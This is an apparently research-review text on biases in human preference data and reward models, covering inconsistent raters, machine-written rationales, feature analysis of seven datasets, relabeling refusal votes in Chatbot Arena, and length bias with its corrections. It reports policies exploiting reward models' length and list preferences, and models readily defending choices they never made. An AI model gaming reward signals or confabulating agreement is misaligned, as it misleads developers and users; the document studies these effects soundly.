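With 30% of labels reversed, the reward model changed its preferred answer on a fifth of the test pairs, but accuracy fell by only 4.5 points because gains offset most of the losses. Out of every 100 pairs, about 12 must have switched from matching the rater's label to contradicting it, and about 8 must have switched the other way.

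Wu then used the reward models to choose among up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the chosen answers with the model trained on the original labels. Selection helped less as more labels were reversed, and stopped helping at 50%. The scores that the models trained on reversed labels gave their own choices still rose with the number of candidates. This was bound to happen, because adding candidates can't lower the highest score, but it could mislead a developer who watched only those scores.

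The reward models' scores also came to track length more closely. Wu reports a Pearson correlation with length of 0.16 for models trained on the original labels and a Spearman correlation of 0.39 for those trained with half the labels reversed. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Pearson measures how well a straight line fits the scores, while Spearman uses only their ranking. The Pearson correlation rose to 0.29 with 30% of the labels reversed and fell back to 0.15 at 50%, where the scores hardly differed from each other, though their ranking still matters for best-of-N selection.

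Reversing half the labels at random removes essentially all information about what raters prefer. The preference for length in a reward model trained on those labels can't have come from the raters, and presumably came from the underlying language model or the training process. A reward model's preference for length therefore doesn't prove that raters shared it.

Wu also reversed only the 30% of pairs whose scores differed least. This changed the preferred answer on 40% of DeBERTa's test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the clearest pairs. Wu treats this as a warning because raters are probably least reliable on close calls. But Wu reversed every close call, whereas an undecided rater choosing at random would get about half of them right and do much less damage.

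### Raters who contradict themselves

Better evidence about unstable preferences comes from people who judged the same thing more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such people in PRISM, where participants scored answers out of 100. They found 44 cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt, and sorted the cases into four types.

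| Type of response | What it means | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no real preference but answers anyway | A routine reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot, depending on what comes to mind | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misread the answer or misunderstood the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
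| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though it may not be settled | Agreement that no insurrection leader can be a good person scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

A rater could reasonably judge the neutral reply about West to be balanced on one day and evasive on another. It is harder to think of a reason for scoring a greeting both 10 and 100. But the researchers assigned the types themselves, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. Their finding that every inconsistent score for a greeting or similar pleasantry was a non-attitude is therefore close to an assumption. They also examined only inconsistent scores, so the table doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among preference labels in general.

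A rater with no preference still has to pick an answer, and an irrelevant feature, such as length, may then decide which one. If these raters picked at random, their choices would average out across a large dataset, but the reward model would learn even a slight tendency to pick the longer answer.

The researchers' other test used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words, and 17% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The wording of a request seems to have changed how harmful it looked, and the wording of an answer might similarly change how good it looks.

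Inconsistent raters also tended to be more lenient. Those at or above the median for inconsistency gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the rest. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

This shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the new verdicts were better. Someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 will look consistent because their scores have little room to differ, so the filter may partly select for severity. Removing people who give unstable scores could also remove people who see more than one side of a hard case. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. They argue that carelessness can't fully explain the inconsistencies, since they persisted among people who passed attention checks. Demographic, political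 and psychological traits poorly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer couldn't easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

### How raters read

Records of how people read provide evidence that doesn't depend on their explanations. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) describe *PreferRead*, a dataset of 1,000 HH-RLHF comparisons, each judged by three people. The researchers blurred the text so that participants had to move the mouse over it to read, and software recorded which words they uncovered and for how long.

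Participants often stopped reading before the end of an answer, especially one they later rejected. They reread something in 54% of comparisons, most often the answer they eventually chose. Among those who reread anything, 74% looked at their chosen answer last. De Langis and colleagues suggest that people were confirming their choice. If so, a rater who then has to explain the choice has just been looking at the winner's good points, which are a poor guide to what caused it.

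Raters who skip the end of an answer could miss a warning or correction there. They might also favor a long answer because they assume it is thorough, without finishing it. The study doesn't test this, and people who uncovered fewer words were no more likely to disagree with other raters. A quick decision may sometimes be reasonable, such as when the first sentence shows that an answer is plainly wrong.

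Participants disagreed more often when they went back and forth between the two answers and when they read more slowly. Those who agreed were more likely to have reread something. A developer could use these patterns to find close calls, but not to learn what a rater liked. In a comparison about flavourings for beef patties, one participant spent a long time on the claim that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon", then chose the answer containing it. The recording doesn't show whether the phrase amused them, confused them or counted against the answer. Unlike the shoppers choosing stockings, participants showed no tendency to favour an answer in one position.

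The blurred text made reading slower and less natural than on a normal labelling platform. The labels were also no more reliable than usual, with participants matching the original HH-RLHF labels 59% of the time.

### Training on reasons

Stated reasons may still be useful in training, because a label alone can fit several different preferences. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested this with simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm should pick up the larger of two cubes, but the larger cube is red in every training example, so the labels fit a preference for large cubes and a preference for red cubes equally well. A short rationale such as "the cube is larger" shows which preference is meant.

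Their method, ReCouPLe, turns this rationale into a direction in a space of numbers. A language model converts the rationale into a list of numbers w, called an embedding, and converts the task description into another, t. A separate network, which training adjusts, converts each recording of the robot's behaviour into a third list, z. The reward is z·t, the sum of the products of matching entries. ReCouPLe then splits z into a part that lies along the rationale's direction and a part at right angles to it:

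z₁ = ((z·w) / (w·w)) w

z₂ = z − z₁

The reward splits in the same way, into z₁·t and z₂·t. Training fits the preference labels using z₁·t alone. The stricter version of the method also penalises any difference in z₂·t between the two recordings. The network can still store the cube's colour in z₂, but colour should no longer explain why one recording won.

The researchers then swapped the colours, so that a reward model relying on red would choose the wrong cube. On the picking task, an ordinary reward model trained on two tasks was right 60% of the time, and the stricter version of ReCouPLe 82%. When the models worked from camera images, the ordinary one was right only 17% of the time, far below chance, and ReCouPLe 71%. But with four tasks and no images, the ordinary model did better at pulling the larger cube, by 91% to 86%. Supplying rationales for only a quarter of the pairs was enough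 for ReCouPLe to reach 78% on the picking task.

The researchers generated the rationales in these tests from the same rules or rewards that determined the preferences, so the rationales were always true. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real rationales may be less reliable. If a rater picks the longer of two answers and wrongly says it is more accurate, ReCouPLe would have to attribute the label to accuracy. Because training can change how the network represents answers, it could fit the label by placing longer answers further along the accuracy direction. The reward model would then treat length as accuracy, and the written reason would make this bias harder to see.

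Other researchers have AI models write the reasons. In *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) showed a language model two answers, told it which one had won, and asked it to explain why. They then trained policies with Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization, and also trained them to generate the explanation.

On Orca, one of the two datasets Just and colleagues used, the policy trained with rationales beat the starting model about 60% of the time after 3,000 examples, with GPT-4o as the judge. Training without rationales took 9,000 examples to reach that rate. The policy trained with rationales also gave answers less than a fifth as long on average and was slightly more accurate on trivia questions. Just and colleagues observed that answers became much shorter when the rationales mentioned conciseness. That may be a welcome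 correction, but it may also mean that the policy learned a bias toward brevity from the model that wrote the rationales, which the original raters might not have shared.

Training on bad rationales made the policy much worse. When the researchers shuffled the rationales so that each one went with the wrong pair, the resulting policy won less than 1% of comparisons against one trained on the originals. When they reversed the rationales' meaning, it won 10%. Raters are unlikely to make errors this crude, and neither error resembles giving a plausible reason that didn't cause the choice.

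The machine-written rationales do resemble that case, because a model that explains a label after seeing which answer won is in much the same position as Wu's participants on the justification page. Its explanation can't show what moved the rater. Models will also defend choices they didn't make. Wu told 15 models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 1.5% of the time when its earlier reasoning was still in the conversation, but 52% of the time when it had given only a choice.

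The rationales from Just and colleagues still improved training, at least as judged by GPT-4o, so a reason can be useful without having caused the choice, though it must be true of the answers. Suppose a rater picks an answer about medication because it is long, then notices that it is also the only one with the correct dose. If the rater gives the dose as the reason, that misstates why they chose the answer, but it is still a good reason to prefer it, and a reward model would benefit from learning it.

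Checking that a reason fits the label is therefore not enough. *RationalRewards* (2026) describes an image-judging system for which a model wrote rationales for existing preference labels, and about 72% passed a consistency check. Such a check can remove explanations that point to the wrong winner or are too vague to identify one. But the participant's praise for the brightness of Lucifer would pass, since it matched the answer that the page presented as the winner. To reject that reason, a developer would have to check whether the answer explained the name.

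## What seven preference datasets reward

Raters' explanations can mislead, so researchers also look for patterns in the choices themselves. Word counts and exclamation marks are obvious features to check, but few researchers would think to count mentions of sustainability in advice about evening wear. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, WIMHF, that first finds how answers differ and then tests which differences predict the labels.

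Movva and colleagues applied their method to seven datasets: HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena, PRISM, Community Alignment, Reddit comments with their upvotes, the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, and the training data of Tulu 3, an open language model. Not all seven record people's choices between AI answers, since people wrote the Reddit comments and, according to *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o supplied the Tulu labels. Movva and colleagues kept only English conversations and removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness may decide those labels and their method would probably miss it.

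### From two answers to a list of features

A dataset can reveal a preference for a feature only if the paired answers differ in that feature. Movva and colleagues call consistent differences between paired answers "measurable preferences" and those that also predict which answer won "expressed preferences." Researchers can study measurable preferences without labels, so they can check a planned dataset before paying raters to label it.

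The method first converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's, which removes much of what the two have in common. The result represents how the answers differ, but no single number in it has a readable meaning.

A sparse autoencoder makes the difference easier to read. This small neural network is trained to convert the 1,536 numbers into 32, called features, and then to rebuild the original numbers from those. Only about four features are non-zero for a typical pair, so the network rebuilds the numbers best if each feature stands for a difference that recurs across many pairs, such as emojis in one answer but not the other. A positive value means that the first answer has more of the feature, and a negative value means that the second does. Movva and colleagues trained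 a separate autoencoder for each dataset, without using the labels.

To name each feature, a language model reads five pairs in which the feature has an especially large value and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". A second model then reads 300 other pairs and marks which answer fits the description better. The researchers kept a feature only if these marks correlated with its values more than chance would explain. Between 16 and 31 of the 32 features passed in each dataset. The average correlation was only 0.33, so the names are rough summaries. Movva and colleagues advise reading the underlying answers before acting on a name.

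The last step is a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature changes the chance of winning:

P(A wins) = σ(a + b·z + c·ℓ)

Here z is the feature's value for the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The regression fits a, b and c to the labels. Because the regression includes ℓ, b reflects how well the feature predicts the label among pairs with the same difference in length. Without ℓ, features that mostly track length would appear among the preferences.

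Movva and colleagues report each effect as a change in win rate, which is the first answer's predicted chance of winning when it has more of the feature minus its chance when the second answer has more. An effect of −31 percentage points means the answer with more of the feature wins about 35 times in 100.

### What the labels favoured

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Effect on win rate (points) | Share of pairs where it varies |
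|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| Chatbot Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic framing that omits criticism | +12 | 10% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasis on sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 | 23% |
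| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |

Formatting has some of the largest effects. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) found the same preference in Arena by a different method. The researchers had an AI model judge which of two answers showed more of each trait on a prepared list, then measured how well those judgements matched the human votes. Structured formatting matched the votes most closely. In another dataset, MultiPref, experts favoured formatted answers a little less than non-experts did, and GPT-4 Turbo favoured them more than either group.

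The average also hides disagreement among raters. Some raters in Community Alignment judged enough conversations for Movva and colleagues to estimate their individual preferences, and about 18% of them preferred paragraphs to lists. Raters differed more on this than on any other feature in the dataset. Learning each rater's preference on this point slightly improved predictions of their later choices.

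The preference against uncertainty in HH-RLHF is harder to interpret because the feature covers both admissions of uncertainty and unhelpful, confused replies to plain questions. A model that says it isn't sure which of two medicines is safer may be giving the most accurate answer available. Raters could reasonably reject the confused replies, but a reward model trained on their labels might learn to penalise both. Movva and colleagues point to earlier research in which training on HH-RLHF made models more overconfident.

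On contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, PRISM's raters favoured answers that engaged with the substance and stayed neutral. They marked answers down by 8 points for asserting definite opinions and by 14 for declining to express any. A developer who saw only the penalty for opinions might train a model to avoid these subjects, which the raters liked even less.

### The same feature can win in one dataset and lose in another

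Each autoencoder learns its own features, so their effects aren't directly comparable across datasets. Movva and colleagues therefore chose 12 general features. They had a language model mark which answer showed more of each feature in 10,000 random comparisons per dataset, then repeated the regression.

Several effects changed sign between datasets. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Arena's voters strongly preferred an informal tone, while the largest effect in PRISM was a preference against one. Reddit users rewarded a critical stance that dwelt on harms, but Community Alignment's raters disliked that stance.

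These reversals may reflect differences in the prompts rather than opposite tastes between the groups. A joke may suit a Reddit thread about a burnt dinner, but it would seem careless in reply to someone asking about abortion. The same people might prefer the joke in the first case and reject it in the second. If so, informality is relevant in both places but helps in one and hurts in the other, and neither result supports a general rule about jokes.

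The reversals become a practical problem when developers train on several datasets at once, as they often do. Suppose informal answers win 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 40% in another, and the prompts don't indicate which audience is asking. A reward model trained on an equal mixture would learn no preference about informality. If the first dataset is three times as large, informal answers win 55% of the combined comparisons. By the formula for an optimal policy, with β at 0.1, a model that started out informal half the time would end up informal 88% of the time. It would follow the first dataset's preference because that dataset was larger, and the difference in size may have depended only on budget.

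### Answers about sustainability

Before looking at any labels, Movva and colleagues found that PRISM and Community Alignment measure different things, even though both projects asked participants for conversations about values. In PRISM, answers to the same prompt differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages at all, while in Community Alignment they differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options.

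The likely cause is how each project produced its answers. PRISM sampled them independently from 21 models. Zhang and colleagues asked a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". In their tests, 60% of answer sets produced with such a request had at least one answer expressing traditional values, up from 15% without it. For values centred on economic and physical security, the share rose from 30% to 53%.

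A model prompted for diverse values will produce them even when the question hardly calls for any. One Community Alignment participant wanted outfit ideas for a formal event, and preferred an answer suggesting a classic black tuxedo to one that said sustainability "should be at the forefront of fashion choices" and recommended renting or thrift shopping. A beginner who wanted help building a website got one answer about planning its content and another about choosing a web host that runs on renewable energy.

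Answers like these help explain the effect of −34 points. Movva and colleagues doubt that hostility to environmentalism is the main reason, because 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. After reading the examples, they concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to the prompts. Politics still seems to have played some part, since the effect's strength varied with raters' political views and country. The estimates imply that about one rater in ten leaned towards answers that mentioned sustainability.

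The labels fit at least two rules. One penalises answers that stray from the question, and the other penalises discussion of sustainability even when it is relevant. The two rules mostly favour the same answers in the sampled prompts, so a reward model could learn either. But if someone asks how to heat a new house, and one answer compares costs while the other compares costs and emissions, the second rule could favour the less informative answer. Movva and colleagues raise this danger but don't report testing whether a reward model trained on the data makes this mistake. A developer could guard against it by adding comparisons in which sustainability is relevant and the better answer discusses it.

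WIMHF can't distinguish the two rules by itself, because the embeddings cover only the answers. It can learn the feature "mentions sustainability" but not "mentions sustainability when nobody asked", unless the answer's wording reveals the question. Here, people had to read the prompts to see the problem.

### How much of the choice the features explain

To judge how much the features miss, Movva and colleagues compared them with a full reward model, a 3-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama trained on the same labels. They call this model a black box because it predicts choices without showing which properties of an answer matter. They compared the two by AUC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a random pair in which the first answer won than to a random pair in which it lost. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

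| Dataset | AUC from the features | AUC from the reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

On average, the nameable features recover 67% of the reward model's gain, but the share varies widely between datasets. In Arena, a few of them predict choices almost as well as the reward model does. In HH-RLHF, they recover less than a third of its gain, so a developer who found nothing alarming in the list of features would still know little about what a model would learn from the labels. Some of the missing information is in the prompts. Adding prompts and prompt-answer interaction terms to the embeddings raised AUC from 0.647 to 0.674 in HH-RLHF, though by less than 0.01 on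 average.

Movva and colleagues also checked the features against 5,000 of the raters' explanations in Community Alignment. They used a language model to check whether each explanation mentioned any of the roughly four features active in the corresponding pair. The model found a match for 60.4% of explanations, compared with 33.3% when the researchers substituted four random inactive features.

This is good evidence that the features describe things people notice, but weaker evidence that they describe what people based their choices on. An active feature is by definition a difference between the answers, so a rater who cites any real difference has a fair chance of matching one, even if they thought of the reason after choosing, as in the choice-blindness experiment. The judging model was also told to ignore direction, so a feature such as "does not discuss AI" counted as a match even if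 the rater praised the discussion of AI.

Movva and colleagues acknowledge that the features only correlate with choices. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, point out that people usually use common sense to infer why someone made a choice. We assume that a student who picked Brown University over Penn State liked its small classes, not its earlier place in the alphabet. A standard preference model lacks this common sense and treats both differences as equally plausible reasons. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore showed people the inferences a model would draw from each choice and let them correct those inferences, which improved the model's predictions of their later choices.

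Holding other features constant can rule out some explanations. Arena's voters marked answers down by 14 points for avoiding sexual content, and Movva and colleagues tested whether this only reflected a dislike of refusals. The effect remained after they controlled for refusal and after they removed every pair containing an explicit refusal. Controls can't account for features that nobody has measured, and counterfactual pairs test a feature's effect more directly.

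A natural experiment also provides evidence about refusals. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes fulfils a nearly identical one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this to compare what users did next in 13 combinations of model and user group with enough data. In seven, a refusal made users about 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. Refusals themselves therefore seem to put some users off, though users who leave a conversation would not necessarily have voted against the answer.

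### Asking a language model for the principles

In an earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) had a language model propose the explanations. They showed it pairs of answers along with the winner and asked for principles that would explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". They grouped similar principles, kept one from each group, and had a model apply each of these to the whole dataset. The principles that best reproduced the original labels formed a "constitution", a short list that a model can use to judge new pairs.

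Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features from WIMHF and Inverse Constitutional AI on each of five datasets. Of WIMHF's 50 features, 43 were statistically significant predictors of the labels, compared with 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI missed Arena's preferences for formatting and unsafe answers, and the effect of sustainability in Community Alignment. It tended to produce broad principles, such as answering the question with specifics. But it did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, and in a regression that combined both sets of features, each set added predictive information that the other lacked.

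Inverse Constitutional AI prompts a language model to explain why the winning response was preferred, which favours reasons that language models tend to give. WIMHF identifies differences between the responses before using the labels, so it can detect one that nobody would offer as a reason. Both methods depend on language models to name the features they find, and neither establishes what caused a choice. Findeis and colleagues add that several constitutions may fit the same labels equally well.

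Their method also revealed a conflict between two datasets. A principle favouring neutrality over information matched 58% of the choices it applied to in PRISM, but 41% in Arena.

### Changing the votes

In the Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one model usually refused a sexual, violent or otherwise objectionable request and the other complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the compliant answer. Movva and colleagues ranked the pairs by the strength of this feature, reversed the labels of the top-ranked pairs (up to 1,000), and trained a new reward model on the relabeled data.

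They tested it on RewardBench 2, which asks a reward model to pick the best of four answers. Accuracy on the safety questions rose from 8.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, to 46.2%. The best reward models score above 90% on these questions. Accuracy on the other skills, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change by more than the margin of error. The original Arena releases held about 240,000 comparisons, so the large gain on safety came from changing a small fraction of the labels.

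Malik and colleagues built each safety question from one answer that doesn't comply and three that do, and only the first counts as correct. A reward model that always preferred refusals would therefore get a perfect score. The 46.2% shows that the reversed labels made the model favour refusals of harmful requests, but not whether it also began to favour refusals of harmless ones. Checking that would require prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

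Reversing these labels also differs from removing a spurious feature, because whether a model complies with a dangerous request is relevant to how good its answer is, and the voters may have known what they were choosing. When Movva and colleagues call such votes misaligned, they are judging what the voters should have wanted. There is a good argument for overruling some of these votes. Arena's voters write their own prompts, so a vote shows what pleased the person asking, and someone who wants instructions for a crime has little reason to consider the harm to its victim.

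That argument doesn't cover every label near the top of the ranking. One of the examples with the strongest refusal feature is a request for an interview with a plane-crash survivor who hints that she ate the other passengers. One model wrote it as dark comedy and the other refused. The comedy would not obviously harm anyone, and a voter who preferred it to a refusal may have been right. The ranking measures how strongly a pair shows the feature, not how much harm the answer could do, so reversing every label above a cut-off treats this case like a request for real criminal help.

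The decision affects public rankings as well as training. When the researchers reversed the same kind of votes and recalculated Arena's scores, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Companies whose models refuse more often would benefit from the correction, so competitors whose models refuse less often have an interest in opposing it.

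In this experiment, the researchers decided which labels were wrong, and the makers of a benchmark decided what counted as improvement. Malik and colleagues tried to keep their own judgement out of disputed areas by excluding several categories, such as subjective questions and requests that treat the model as human. A developer could apply the same caution to the labels by defining what counts as harmful in writing, having people who didn't cast the votes check each pair against that definition, and publishing the changes. Where the reviewers disagree, the developer could drop the comparison instead of reversing it.

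## Longer answers

Movva and colleagues held word count constant so that it wouldn't obscure the features they were looking for. Researchers have tried harder to remove length than any other feature, partly because it is easy to measure. By 2023 several groups had noticed that RLHF makes answers longer, but most had dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced it mainly to the reward model.

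### From the labels to the policy

The researchers tracked answer length during training on three datasets. WebGPT contains people's judgements of answers to open-ended questions. Stack uses upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. RLCD has no human labels, because a language model wrote a good answer and a deliberately worse one for each prompt. The table gives length in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

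| Dataset | How often the longer answer won | Correlation between score and length | Average length before RLHF | Average length after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 | 230 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 | 257 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 | 94 |

WebGPT's policy lengthened its answers the most, even though its labels favoured length the least. The correlation of 0.72 means that length accounted for roughly half of the variation in reward model scores among answers to the same prompt. It doesn't mean that the reward model favoured length more than the raters did, because even a model that had learned only a slight preference for longer answers would have a correlation close to 1. The WebGPT reward model was not far from this case. It predicted 61.5% of unseen labels, while always picking the longer answer would have predicted 55.7%.

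To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently the reward models predicted each label during training. Most predictions stayed close to 50/50. Confident predictions tended to favour the longer answer, and so did the great majority of confident mistakes. The reward models seem to have learned about length from a minority of easy pairs and to have learned little from the rest.

The researchers then asked how much of the policy's higher reward came from length. They sorted answers into 20-token bands and compared answers within each band before and after training. Improvement within bands accounted for 53% of the gain in reward on Stack, 27% on RLCD and only 2% on WebGPT. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few of the trained policy's answers were short enough to compare with the earlier ones. A stronger penalty on drift kept the policy's answers to about 120 tokens, and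 the figure was then 15%.

They also trained policies without any reward model, using a score that depended only on length:

R(y) = 1 − |length(y)/L − 1|

The score is highest when an answer has the target length L, and falls as the answer gets longer or shorter. On WebGPT, a policy trained on this score beat the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. On Stack the figures were 59% and 58%, and on RLCD 64% and 63%. The judges were AI models, but their tendency to favor longer answers can't fully explain these results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced even longer text on WebGPT and RLCD and won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the policy had to reach the target length by being more descriptive.

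Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found similar growth in summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred summaries that were only slightly longer than those they rejected, but the model's summaries doubled in length after RLHF. In a second task, based on HH-RLHF, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained a list. After training, about half of the model's answers did. The labels showed no overall preference for lists, so training didn't simply exaggerate what raters liked.

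Eisenstein and colleagues tried to prevent such problems by averaging five reward models, each built on a separately trained language model. The average was more reliable than a single reward model, but all five gave higher scores to longer answers and lists, so the average did too. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this mathematically. Averaging removes errors that differ between models, but training still converges on any bias they share.

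### Penalising length and balancing the labels

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for each token or character:

corrected score = r(x, y) − α · length(y)

This assumes that each additional token raises the reward model's score by the same undeserved amount, whatever the prompt and the length of the answer. The right value of α also depends on the reward model, since one model's scores may range far more widely than another's. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, tried a penalty of 0.001 per character on many reward models. It helped most of them, but it did not help one that strongly favoured long answers, and it biased others towards short answers.

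In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, a length penalty scaled to the spread of the rewards made training fail on two of the three datasets. On RLCD it cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but the policy won only 44% of comparisons against ordinary RLHF. Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty can also make a policy overconfident. Developers still use length penalties because they are easy to add. For example, *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used one in training a model to help people recognise AI-written text.

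Another option is to balance the data before training the reward model. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until the longer answer won as often as it lost at each difference in length. The reward model's accuracy on unseen labels fell on all three datasets, from 61.5% to 52.6% on WebGPT, from 70% to 61.9% on Stack, and from 80% to 73.1% on RLCD. Some loss is unavoidable, because the unseen labels still favour longer answers and a model that ignores length predicts them less accurately. But 52.6% is hardly better than guessing, so the WebGPT model had learned very little besides length.

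Lower accuracy didn't always produce a worse policy. On Stack, the policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than before RLHF, and beat the ordinary policy 57% of the time. On RLCD, balancing barely reduced the reward model's correlation with length.

A change that didn't target length worked more consistently. The researchers added pairs that ranked a rejected answer to the right question above a preferred answer to a different question. The correlation with length fell to between 0.35 and 0.43, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Perhaps these pairs gave the reward model another easily learned feature to use besides length, which was whether an answer addressed the question.

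### Separating length from quality

Instead of penalising length afterwards, developers can train one part of a reward model to absorb it and then discard that part. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, did this with a product of experts, a method that multiplies the outputs of two models:

combined output ∝ main model's output × small model's output

The main model had 7 billion parameters and the small one 560 million. The small model also trained at a higher learning rate and read text with random noise added, which made it hard to learn anything but crude patterns such as length. The two models learned to predict the labels together. Once the small model had accounted for length, the main model gained little by learning it too. The developers then used only the main model to train the policy.

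The method treats whatever the small model learns as unwanted, though a crude pattern can still be a good reason to prefer an answer. It also removed only part of the length bias. The average length of one policy's answers grew from 513 to 586, instead of to 689 with an ordinary reward model. The main model's scores still had a correlation of 0.24 with length for two base models, instead of 0.39 for one and 0.26 for the other. Human judges preferred the corrected policy's answers to the ordinary policy's about 57% of the time, counting ties as half.

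Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, put both parts in one reward model. Its last layer produces two scores, q for quality and ℓ for length. Their sum has to predict the labels, and training also minimises

|ρ(q, length)| − ρ(ℓ, length) + |w_q · w_ℓ|

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation, and w_q and w_ℓ are the weights that produce the two scores. The first term pushes the correlation between quality and length towards zero, the second makes ℓ follow length closely, and the third penalizes overlap in the information the two scores use. Developers discard ℓ before training the policy.

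The correlation between the quality score q and length fell to about zero, while accuracy on unseen labels fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the score still favoured longer answers. Raters had chosen the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. The score matched their choice in 82.4% of those pairs, but in only 45.4% of the pairs where they had chosen the shorter answer. These figures imply that the score ranked the longer answer higher in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model and 66% for the raters. The correlation was probably near zero despite this preference because it pools answers to different prompts. It can be zero overall even if the score usually favours the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

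### Subtracting a curve

Huang and colleagues corrected scores after training, without changing the reward model. They assumed that each score is the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on length:

r(x, y) = quality(x, y) + b(length(y))

To estimate b, they fitted a smooth curve to the scores of many answers, which gave the typical score at each length. They then subtracted that typical score from each answer's score. In the invented example below, answers of 100, 300 and 500 words typically score 1.0, 1.8 and 2.0. The last column shows the scores under a fixed penalty of 0.004 per word instead, which matches the slope of the curve between 100 and 300 words.

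| Answer | Words | Score | Typical score at that length | Score minus the curve | Score minus the fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 300 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| C | 500 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The reward model originally ranked C first. Both corrections rank A first, because A scores unusually well for a short answer, but the fixed penalty puts C further behind B than the curve does. The typical score hardly rises after 300 words, so the curve subtracts only slightly more from C than from B, while the fixed penalty subtracts the same amount for every extra word.

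Subtracting the whole curve is justified only if long answers are, on average, no better than short ones, an assumption Huang and colleagues state. If half of the 0.8-point rise between 100 and 300 words came from more useful content, the fair correction to B's lead over A would be 0.4 points, and B would still win by 0.1.

Across 33 reward models, curve subtraction reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02. Applying a fixed penalty and then the curve raised accuracy by an average of 3.11 percentage points on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers. Training policies on uncorrected scores lowered their average performance on eight tests of knowledge and reasoning, and either correction made the drop smaller.

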